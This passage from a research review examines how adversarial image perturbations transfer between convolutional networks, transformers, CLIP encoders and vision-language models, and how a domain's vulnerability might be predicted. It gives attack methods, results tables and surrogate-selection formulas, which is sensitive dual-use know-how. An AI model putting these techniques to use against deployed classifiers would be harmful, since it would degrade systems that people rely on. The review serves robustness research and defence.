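The outline-preserving method of Jeong and colleagues changes the generator and keeps a convolutional surrogate, VGG-16. It grew out of their observation that a generator's early blocks keep an object's outline while later ones lose it. Stronger attacks tended to keep the outline better in the early blocks. The averaged copy of the generator has weights θ′ that follow the trained weights θ:

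$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

The penalty for drifting from this copy applies only when the cosine similarity between their features falls below a threshold in either of the first two residual blocks.

Their ablation suggests that the outlines are not the main cause of the improvement. The attack of Zhang and colleagues left the nine specialised classifiers with 51.07% accuracy. Averaging the weights lowered this to 47.91%, and adding the term that preserves early features lowered it further to 47.10%, so four-fifths of the gain came from averaging. The shares were more even with a U-Net generator instead, where averaging lowered accuracy from 53.89% to 51.20% and the early-feature term lowered it further to 49.03%.

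Added to Nakka and Salzmann's attack, the method lowered the accuracy of twelve convolutional ImageNet networks by a further 8.3 points on average, but that of six transformers by only 2.2. The further reduction was 0.3 points for ViT-B and 0.6 for ViT-L, which use attention over the whole image, and 6.5 for Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows. An improved pattern for convolutional networks therefore carries over poorly to plain transformers, as the shared-filter explanation predicts.

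A second set of targets seems to contradict this. Jeong and colleagues tested the generators on street scenes, where a network must label every pixel, and on object detection. The scores below are out of 100, and the attack is that of Zhang and colleagues at a budget of 10:

| Target | Task | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, convolutional | Street scenes | 76.21 | 23.89 |
| SegFormer, transformer | Street scenes | 71.89 | 25.60 |
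| Faster R-CNN, convolutional | Object detection | 61.01 | 28.43 |
| DETR, transformer | Object detection | 62.36 | 21.01 |

The perturbation harmed the transformers about as much as the convolutional networks, although the task had also changed. But DETR normally applies attention to the output of a convolutional network, and SegFormer has small convolutions throughout, so neither is a pure transformer. All four networks may therefore contain the filters that the perturbation disrupts.

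### CLIP and the claim of one perturbation for everything

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption receive similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of label descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". The image encoder can be a convolutional network or a transformer.

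Some generator attacks use CLIP as a guide alongside an ordinary surrogate. One of them, GAMA, reduced accuracy on the nine specialised classifiers in Jeong and colleagues' comparison to 48.56%, only 2.5 points lower than the attack without CLIP did. PDCL-Attack, which also uses CLIP, did better, but adding the outline-preserving method to it improved the result by less than a point. Jeong and colleagues suspect that CLIP's objective overrides the detail their method tries to preserve.

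Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used CLIP encoders themselves as surrogates. They claim that a single universal perturbation can transfer across data, domains, models and tasks at once. The perturbation lowers the cosine similarity between the embeddings of clean and perturbed ImageNet photographs, at a budget of 12. They drew surrogates from pools of 16, 32 or 64 encoders and used only a quarter of the pool at each step, choosing the encoders with the highest scores

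$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

R_i is a running average of the similarity on encoder i, which is high when the perturbation hardly affects that encoder. The number of times encoder i has been selected so far is n_i, and n is the total over all encoders. After 1,000 selections, an encoder used 10 times gets a bonus of 1.18 and one used 100 times gets 0.37, so rarely used encoders get selected again.

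They tested nine other CLIP encoders, two convolutional and seven transformers, on eight picture collections. Success is the share of clean accuracy lost: a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table gives five of the collections and the average over all eight:

| Surrogate for the universal perturbation | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Food | Cars | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
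| GoogLeNet, ImageNet classifier | 69.3% | 67.8% | 46.7% | 24.8% | 27.0% | 42.0% |
| Three convolutional ImageNet classifiers | 93.4% | 73.5% | 46.0% | 28.5% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 41.3% | 36.4% | 24.2% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 24.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 70.2% | 51.3% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 51.6% |
| One CLIP encoder, basic objective | 88.3% | 72.3% | 49.9% | 26.3% | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| Pool of 16 CLIP encoders | 97.5% | 89.3% | 74.8% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 69.2% |
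| Pool of 64 CLIP encoders | 97.8% | 89.4% | 80.1% | 64.6% | 63.4% | 75.6% |

The first four rows are earlier methods, and the two that start from ImageNet classifiers may use slightly smaller perturbations.

Most of the gain came from enlarging the pool of encoders. Going from one encoder to 16 added 21 points, while choosing encoders by score instead of at random added 2.3. Huang and colleagues call the score the main reason the method works, but their results suggest that variety among the surrogates matters more. They also report that the choice of images used to compute the perturbation hardly mattered.

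The rows for CLIP's ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, which come from the same earlier method, show the same asymmetry as on ImageNet. The transformer surrogate did twice as well against targets that were mostly transformers. Huang and colleagues also found that convolutional CLIP surrogates did poorly against transformers, while transformer surrogates still affected convolutional targets. Yet perturbations from ordinary convolutional classifiers beat those from the CLIP ResNet and matched those from CLIP's ViT-B/16 on average. A convolutional surrogate can therefore produce a perturbation that harms transformers trained on different images with a different objective. This is hard to reconcile with the view that transfer depends on a weakness peculiar to convolution.

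The target network is the same for all eight datasets, and only the pictures and label descriptions change. The result therefore shows that one pattern disrupts an encoder whatever the picture, as universal perturbations generally do, but it doesn't test whether networks trained on separate domains share a weakness. The highest rates are also on tiny pictures. The perturbation is 224 pixels wide, so these pictures were presumably enlarged before it was added, which leaves the perturbation's fine detail intact. Random noise might do much of the same damage to these pictures, but the comparison doesn't include it.

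To test the claim about tasks, Huang and colleagues added the perturbation to pictures that four vision-language models described or answered questions about. With the pool of 64, the models lost 4% to 67% of their clean scores, averaging 38%. BLIP2 lost 59% and MiniGPT-4 only 19%, although both use the same image encoder. MiniGPT-4 takes pictures 448 pixels wide and BLIP2 364, so the researchers stretched the perturbation by different factors, giving it different frequencies in cycles per pixel. The two also use different language models, so the gap can't be attributed to frequency alone.

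### Shared training data

Transfer between the two families doesn't require shared weights or sliding filters, but in most of these experiments the surrogate and the target were trained on some of the same images. DINO, MAE and the supervised ViT-B/16 were all trained on ImageNet, as were Wu and colleagues' ImageNet targets. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers probably started from ImageNet weights.

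Huang and colleagues kept the nine target encoders out of their pools, but some encoders in the pools were trained on the same data as the targets. The pool of 16 includes encoders trained on LAION-2B and DataComp, two web collections that were each also used to train one target. The pool of 32 adds an encoder trained on WebLI, and the pool of 64 adds several trained on MetaCLIP's data, which was used to train two more targets. Average success rose from 69.2% with 16 encoders to 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64, while the number of targets that shared training data with the pool grew from two to four. The larger pools are also more varied, so the overlap may explain only part of the rise. OpenAI trained the other five targets on a private collection.

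Perturbations carry traces of the data used to train the model that produced them. CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced perturbations that resemble such images, while general encoders produced shapes like buildings and fragments of text. If training data shape perturbations in this way, a transformer trained only on X-rays might resist a perturbation made from photographs, but none of the transformers attacked in these studies was trained on a single specialised domain.

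## Predicting which domains are vulnerable

A correct explanation of cross-domain transfer should help estimate how vulnerable a classifier is before anyone attacks it. For example, a hospital with its own skin-lesion classifier could take a measurement and estimate how much accuracy the classifier would lose to a perturbation made for photographs.

The explanations for transfer suggest several measurements that might predict a domain's vulnerability. Some concern the images: their size, their distribution of pixel values and spatial frequencies, and how strongly they activate the filters that photographs activate in a surrogate's middle layer. Others concern the classifier and its task: whether it started from ImageNet weights, how many classes it has, how close its images lie to a decision boundary, and how many errors it makes under random noise.

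### Four collections under one attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers for four collections of small pictures, which makes a convenient test. The figures below are for their basic attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. The classifiers differ in clean accuracy, so the last column gives the relative fall, the share of clean accuracy lost:

| Collection | Width in pixels | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Relative fall |
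|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 74.27% | 22.47% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 93.78% | 57.38% | 38.8% |
| STL-10 | 96 | 10 | 77.59% | 69.45% | 10.5% |
| SVHN | 32 | 10 | 96.03% | 90.44% | 5.8% |

Chance in the generator's training does not explain the order. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the accuracy after attack had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on each collection.

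Three comparisons within the table are informative:

- **CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100** come from the same large collection of tiny photographs and have the same resolution. Their images can hardly explain why one classifier lost 39% of its accuracy and the other 70%.
- **CIFAR-10 and STL-10** have nine of their ten classes in common, such as cats, ships and trucks. Their labels can hardly explain why one lost 39% and the other 10%.
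- **CIFAR-10 and SVHN** have the same resolution and number of classes, but SVHN consists of house numbers. Its classifier lost only 6%.

A predictor computed only from images therefore can't separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and one computed only from labels can't separate CIFAR-10 from STL-10.

### Which measurements rank them correctly

Four collections form six pairs, and for each pair a predictor can name the more vulnerable collection, name the wrong one, or leave the pair undecided. The table scores eight predictors in this way:

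| Predictor | Order it implies, most vulnerable first | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer activations similar to ImageNet's | STL-10, then both CIFARs, then SVHN | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ImageNet weights as the starting point | None, if all four started the same way | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Pixel spread close to ImageNet's | SVHN last | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Resolution close to ImageNet's | STL-10 first | 1 | 2 | 3 |
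| Useful information in fine detail | Both CIFARs before SVHN | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Number of classes | CIFAR-100 first | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Error on clean images, as a stand-in for decision margin | CIFAR-100, STL-10, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Error under random noise | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Some of these rankings are inferred rather than measured. Nobody appears to have compared the four collections' middle-layer activations, so that ranking is based on where the images came from. The fine-detail ranking assumes that what Bernhard and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 also holds for CIFAR-100. The noise ranking comes from Tsuzuku and Sato's networks, and it holds even though they gave SVHN three times the noise budget. They did not test STL-10.

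The classifier's error on clean images predicts vulnerability best, with only STL-10 and CIFAR-10 in the wrong order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random order of four collections has a 1 in 6 chance of getting at most one pair wrong. At least one of seven independent random orders would do this well 72% of the time.

Having more classes could plausibly make a domain more vulnerable, because a perturbation only has to raise one wrong class's score above the right one's. If each wrong class had an independent 1% chance of overtaking the right one, the predicted label would change for 9% of pictures with ten classes and 63% with a hundred. Real classes aren't independent, because a picture of a ship is rarely close to more than a few other classes. Fitted to CIFAR-10's 39% loss, the same formula would predict a loss of more than 99% for CIFAR-100.

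The specialised classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft, each with at least 100 classes, also lost far more accuracy than the STL-10 and SVHN classifiers, but they were probably initialised with ImageNet weights, which could explain the larger loss too.

Decision margin is the smallest change to an image that gives it a different label. If f_k(x) is the classifier's score for class k and y is the predicted class, then for a limit on each pixel value the margin is roughly

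$$m(x) \approx \min_{k \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_k(x) \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the lead over class k, and the denominator is how fast that lead shrinks when every pixel value moves in the worst direction. If the lead is 6 and shrinks by 1.5 per unit of change, the margin is 4, well within a budget of 10.

Only the classifier's owner can calculate the margin, because doing so requires the target's weights. The margin may also predict little about transfer to ordinary networks. An attack computed on such a network's own weights fools it on nearly every picture, so nearly every margin is smaller than the budget. Transfer depends on how far an image can move in the directions of a surrogate's perturbations before the target misclassifies it.

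### Similar images and little transfer

STL-10 is the most instructive of the four because its images come from ImageNet, reduced to 96 by 96 pixels. If similarity between the source and target images were enough for transfer, STL-10 should have lost the most accuracy, but it lost only 10%.

The idea that similarity matters comes partly from Nakka and Salzmann, who found that paintings excite much the same middle-layer filters as ImageNet photographs, while X-rays excite different ones. They based this on plots of the 80 most active channels (a channel is the feature map of one filter) for 500 images from each collection. Generators trained on paintings also fooled ImageNet networks more often than generators trained on X-rays, at average rates of 87.8% and 62.0%.

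They compared the plots by eye, but the comparison is easy to turn into a number. If a_k(D) is the average response of filter k to the images in collection D, the similarity between collections D and D′ could be the cosine

$$s(D, D') = \frac{\sum_k a_k(D)\, a_k(D')}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k(D)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k a_k(D')^2}}$$

For example, if three filters have average responses of 9, 5 and 1 to photographs and 8, 6 and 1 to paintings, the cosine similarity between the two domains is 0.99. If the same filters' responses to X-rays are 1, 4 and 9, the similarity between X-rays and photographs is 0.37. The calculation needs only a surrogate model and some sample images, so an attacker could do it without access to the target.

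Even in Nakka and Salzmann's own results, similarity to ImageNet identifies only the extreme case. Averaged over the same 25 combinations of surrogate and target, generators trained on comics reached 90.8%, slightly more than the 89.4% for those trained on ImageNet photographs. If similarity predicted the ranking, ImageNet would have come first. The measure may help an attacker rule out X-rays, but it doesn't rank the collections that resemble photographs.

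Their comparison also addresses a different question, because it varies the generator's training images and keeps ImageNet networks as the targets. Predicting which domain is vulnerable means varying the target, so the target's network matters as well as its images. The STL-10 classifier was correct on only 77.59% of clean pictures in ten classes, so it may have learned rather different features from an ImageNet network, even though it saw ImageNet photographs. The STL-10 result is therefore evidence that image similarity isn't sufficient for transfer. It doesn't show that similarity is irrelevant, since SVHN, the least photograph-like collection, lost even less accuracy.

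### Randomising the mean and spread

Pixel statistics are a simpler kind of similarity. A network usually subtracts a fixed mean from every pixel value and divides by a fixed spread before processing an image. For pixel values from 0 to 1, ImageNet networks use means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and spreads of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The four small-image classifiers all use 0.5 for both, so this scaling can't explain any ranking among them.

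SVHN's pixel values also have about half the spread of ImageNet's, which can support opposite predictions. A perturbation of fixed size is larger relative to a low-contrast picture, which suggests that SVHN should be especially vulnerable. But a generator trained on high-contrast photographs may not suit low-contrast pictures, which suggests that SVHN should be less vulnerable. The attack's result agrees with the second prediction, though other properties of SVHN could also explain it.

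The random rescaling module that Zhang and colleagues used during the generator's training changes an image x to

$$\mathrm{RN}(x) = \sigma\,\frac{x - \mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu$$

where μ and σ are ImageNet's mean and spread and the module draws μ′ and σ′ at random. The surrogate then subtracts μ and divides by σ, which leaves (x − μ′)/σ′. In effect, the surrogate processes the picture with another developer's scaling. They drew σ′ from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.75, so the surrogate typically received pictures with less than a third of the usual contrast.

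Averaged over the four ImageNet surrogates, the module lowered accuracy by a further 4.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on SVHN, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on STL-10. With the VGG-16 surrogate, the gains on SVHN and STL-10 are several times larger than the variation between random seeds, so they aren't noise. But they don't explain why SVHN is so resistant. Its classifier lost an average of 7.3 points of accuracy without the module and 10.2 with it, while the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 30.6 without it.

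The module also may not work by imitating the target's statistics. It helped against bird, car and aircraft classifiers and against other ImageNet networks, which use exactly ImageNet's scaling. For example, it lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet Inception-v3 from 38.58% to 14.24% with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate. A mean σ′ of 0.75 also worked better than smaller values, although the small-picture classifiers use 0.5. Low contrast may instead make the generator's training task harder and its patterns more general.

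With a VGG-19 surrogate, randomly cropping, flipping and changing the colours of the training pictures weakened the attack on the specialised classifiers, raising their average accuracy from 58.71% to 62.29%. The randomised scaling strengthened the attack, lowering that average to 47.78%.

### The ranking depends on the surrogate

A measurement taken only on the target gives one ranking, whatever the attacker does. The relative falls under the basic attack of Zhang and colleagues show how far that can be from the truth:

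| Surrogate | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.7% | 38.8% | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| VGG-19 | 68.9% | 38.3% | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 54.9% | 30.2% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| DenseNet-169 | 47.5% | 23.2% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| All four together | 70.7% | 41.4% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 bird classifier | 26.5% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 4.5% |

CIFAR-100 always loses the most accuracy and CIFAR-10 the second most. SVHN and STL-10 swap places when DenseNet-169 is the surrogate, but they differ by only 0.3 points. The gap is larger with randomised scaling, where the same surrogate lowers SVHN's accuracy by 15.1% and STL-10's by 11.3%.

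The sizes of the falls vary more across surrogates than their order does. CIFAR-10 loses between 12% and 41%, depending on the surrogate, so a useful forecast would have to account for the surrogate. STL-10 loses 8% to 11% whatever the surrogate. One would expect such a constant loss if the classifier were mostly reacting to disturbance in general and not to a pattern it shares with the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, which would show whether this is the case.

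Properties of the surrogate alone haven't been good predictors either, even within one dataset. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper, ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well they resist white-box attacks, divides them into ten groups, and compares the groups' robustness with how well perturbations computed on them transfer. The correlations lie between −0.5 and 0.5 for the attacks tested, and the paper concludes that a surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten groups, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero, so the result can't rule out a moderate relationship. Springer and colleagues did find better transfer from surrogates trained to resist very small perturbations.

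Other candidate predictors are more general properties of the networks. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work that links transfer to a network's complexity and to how closely perturbations align with its weights, and other work that found similar perturbations in related architectures. These properties could help in choosing a surrogate, but they don't describe the images or task of an unseen domain.

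### Adversarial transfer and knowledge transfer

*Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the most formal attempt to predict which domains are vulnerable. It compares the transfer of perturbations with knowledge transfer, which is how well a network trained on one task can be adapted to another.

They measure adversarial transfer in two ways. Let δ₁(x) be the perturbation, within a fixed length, that changes the output of network f₁ the most on image x, and let δ₂(x) be the same for f₂. The first measure compares how much each perturbation changes f₂:

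$$\alpha_1(x) = \frac{\ell\big(f_2(x),\, f_2(x+\delta_1(x))\big)}{\ell\big(f_2(x),\, f_2(x+\delta_2(x))\big)}$$

where ℓ is the size of the change in the output. A value of 1 means that the borrowed perturbation does as much damage as one made for f₂ itself. In a picture of two pixels, suppose f₂ has a single output that rises by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel and by 4 for each unit added to the second. With a perturbation of length 1, the best attack changes the output by 5. If f₁ responds only to the first pixel, its perturbation changes f₂ by 3, and α₁ is 0.6. This is also the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients.

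The measure α₂ captures how consistently the direction of the change that δ₁ causes in the output of f₁ is related to the direction of the change it causes in the output of f₂. For each image, scaling both changes to length 1 and multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a table. α₂ is the overall size of the table after averaging over all images. It is high if the two changes are related in the same way from image to image, because the entries add up, and low if they are independent, because the entries cancel out. The table can have 1,000 rows and 10 columns, so the measure works even when the two networks have unrelated labels.

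Liang and colleagues prove that these quantities, in a generalised form, determine how closely one network's gradients can match the other's after a linear adjustment. Networks with closely matching gradients also compute similar functions, so one can replace the other if given a new final layer. They also prove the reverse, that good knowledge transfer indicates adversarial transfer. In experiments on diverse datasets, they report a positive correlation between the two kinds of transfer.

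α₁ itself is not a forecast, because calculating it requires an attack on the target with full access to its weights. The same is true of the other standard measures that Gu and colleagues list in their survey. One of these, the interest class rank, records how far the correct class drops in the classifier's ranking of labels. A drop to second place and a drop to 500th both count as one error in the fooling rate, but the rank separates them. All of these measures describe an attack that has already taken place.

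Researchers can use knowledge transfer to estimate beforehand whether a domain is vulnerable. They can freeze the surrogate and train a new final layer on labelled images from the unseen domain. If the resulting model is accurate, the theory suggests that the surrogate's perturbations will transfer to that domain.

STL-10 looks like a counterexample. Its pictures are ImageNet photographs of common objects and animals, so an ImageNet network with a new final layer should classify them very well, yet the perturbations transferred poorly. The theory may still explain this, because it compares the adapted surrogate with a particular target network, not with the correct labels. The STL-10 classifier is wrong on 22% of pictures, so a surrogate can be good at the task and still compute a different function from the target. If that is the explanation, the measurement requires the target's outputs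 as well as labelled images.

The proofs also assume perturbations so small that the network's response is nearly linear. A budget that lets every pixel value change by up to 10 may be too large for that assumption to hold.

### Ranking images instead of domains

Other methods try to predict which individual images, or which perturbed versions of them, will fool an unseen network. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) describes three that rely on surrogate networks. Levy and colleagues estimate how well each perturbed image will transfer by running it through several surrogates, so an image that fools four out of five ranks above one that fools two. Raina and Gales measure the smallest perturbation that changes a surrogate's answer, then train a separate network to recognise images for which it is small. Karunanayake and colleagues count the gradient entries that are close to zero.

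Liang, Liu and Pun propose a measure that needs no classifier for the task. Their object texture intensity adds up the strength of the edges inside the main object:

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\big\lVert\, \mathrm{object}(x) \odot (s * x)\,\big\rVert_1$$

Here C, H and W are the numbers of colour channels, rows and columns, object(x) is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and s * x is the output of a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. If the average edge strength inside the object is 40, an object covering a quarter of the picture scores 10 and one covering four-fifths scores 32. Low scores indicate vulnerable images. The reasoning is that small or blurry objects provide less evidence for the right label, so a smaller perturbation can change it.

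They ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by this score and attacked the 10% with the lowest scores. Averaged over six attacks and several unseen networks, the success rate was 13.4% higher than for randomly chosen photographs. The gain was 12.2% for adversarially trained networks. The score also identified vulnerable images among 200 medical images in which networks had to outline polyps, though in that test the surrogate and the targets had the same task.

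Part of the gain may not come from the attack. Liang, Liu and Pun define the success rate as the share of all selected images that the target misclassifies after the attack, which includes images it would have misclassified anyway. They note that small objects with weak texture are hard to classify. Selecting images of such objects raises the error rate even without an attack, and it is unclear by how much without the clean error on the selected images.

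The measure was not designed to rank domains, and simply extending it to do so would probably fail. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar pictures, so their average scores should be close, but their classifiers lost very different shares of accuracy. SVHN's pictures have mostly low frequencies, which suggests weak texture and a low score, yet its classifier was the most resistant of the four. Training on smooth pictures does not push a classifier to depend on strong texture, so the same score can indicate different levels of vulnerability in different domains.

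Transfer is hard to predict even within one domain. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured how often perturbed versions of an image fooled each of many other networks. Very few images reached an average transfer rate of 0.8. When the perturbation was meant to produce one particular wrong label, the average rate was 0.02 and no image exceeded 0.6. They conclude that transfer is a local property that depends on the particular image, and that it is difficult to predict for a single example. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites their result as evidence that reliable predictions of this kind are nearly impossible. The average for a whole domain may be easier to predict, because differences between individual images partly cancel out.

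### A study that could validate a predictor

No published study appears to have predicted cross-domain vulnerability and then tested the prediction on held-out domains. Liang, Zhang and colleagues correlate two kinds of transfer, and the methods for ranking images work within a single task. Such a test is feasible with existing tools, although it would require training many networks.

A study testing predictors of vulnerability would need about 30 domains. With that many, it would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result for a predictor whose true correlation with vulnerability is 0.5. The domains should include medical scans, satellite pictures, handwriting and drawings as well as photographs. For each domain, the researchers would train two architectures from random weights and from ImageNet weights, with three random seeds each, for a total of 360 target networks.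 The difference in vulnerability between the two starting points within a domain would directly measure the effect of ImageNet pretraining.

Natural domains differ in many ways at once, so some of the domains tested should be deliberate variants of others. CIFAR-100's classes are organized into 20 broader groups, so a classifier trained on the groups would have fewer labels but the same images. Shrinking STL-10 to 32 pixels would change the resolution but keep the labels. Images should be resized to the network's input size before perturbations are added, since resizing can erase fine stripes.

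The outcome to predict could build on a quantity from *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023). It defines a network's "receivability" as how well perturbations made on other networks work against it, calculated as the length of the vector of its error rates against each surrogate. If three surrogates cause errors on 40%, 70% and 10% of images, the receivability is 0.81. This number grows as surrogates are added, so an average over a fixed panel would be easier to interpret. The panel should include a convolutional network, a transformer and at least one network that never trained on ImageNet. The study should also subtract the damage from noise of equal size. For domain d and one surrogate, the outcome would then be

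$$y_d = \frac{A_{\text{noise}} - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where each A is an accuracy. If a classifier falls from 90% to 81% under noise and to 45% under attack, y is 0.4. Several budgets are necessary because large ones hide differences. The paper that defines receivability found that many models reached a 100% error rate at a budget of 8.

The researchers would record every predictor before running any attack. They would fit the forecast on some domains and test it on the others, holding out whole families, such as all medical collections, at a time. Otherwise a forecast for CIFAR-10 could succeed merely because CIFAR-100 was among the fitted domains. If ŷ_d is the forecast and ȳ is the average outcome in the fitted domains, a suitable score is

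$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_d (y_d - \hat y_d)^2}{\sum_d (y_d - \bar y)^2}$$

with both sums over the held-out domains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the forecast did no better than guessing the average every time.

Clean error, class count and noise error should serve as the baseline, since they are easy to measure and did comparatively well on the four small collections. Activation similarity, frequency overlap and ancestry would be worth including only if they raised the score on held-out domains.
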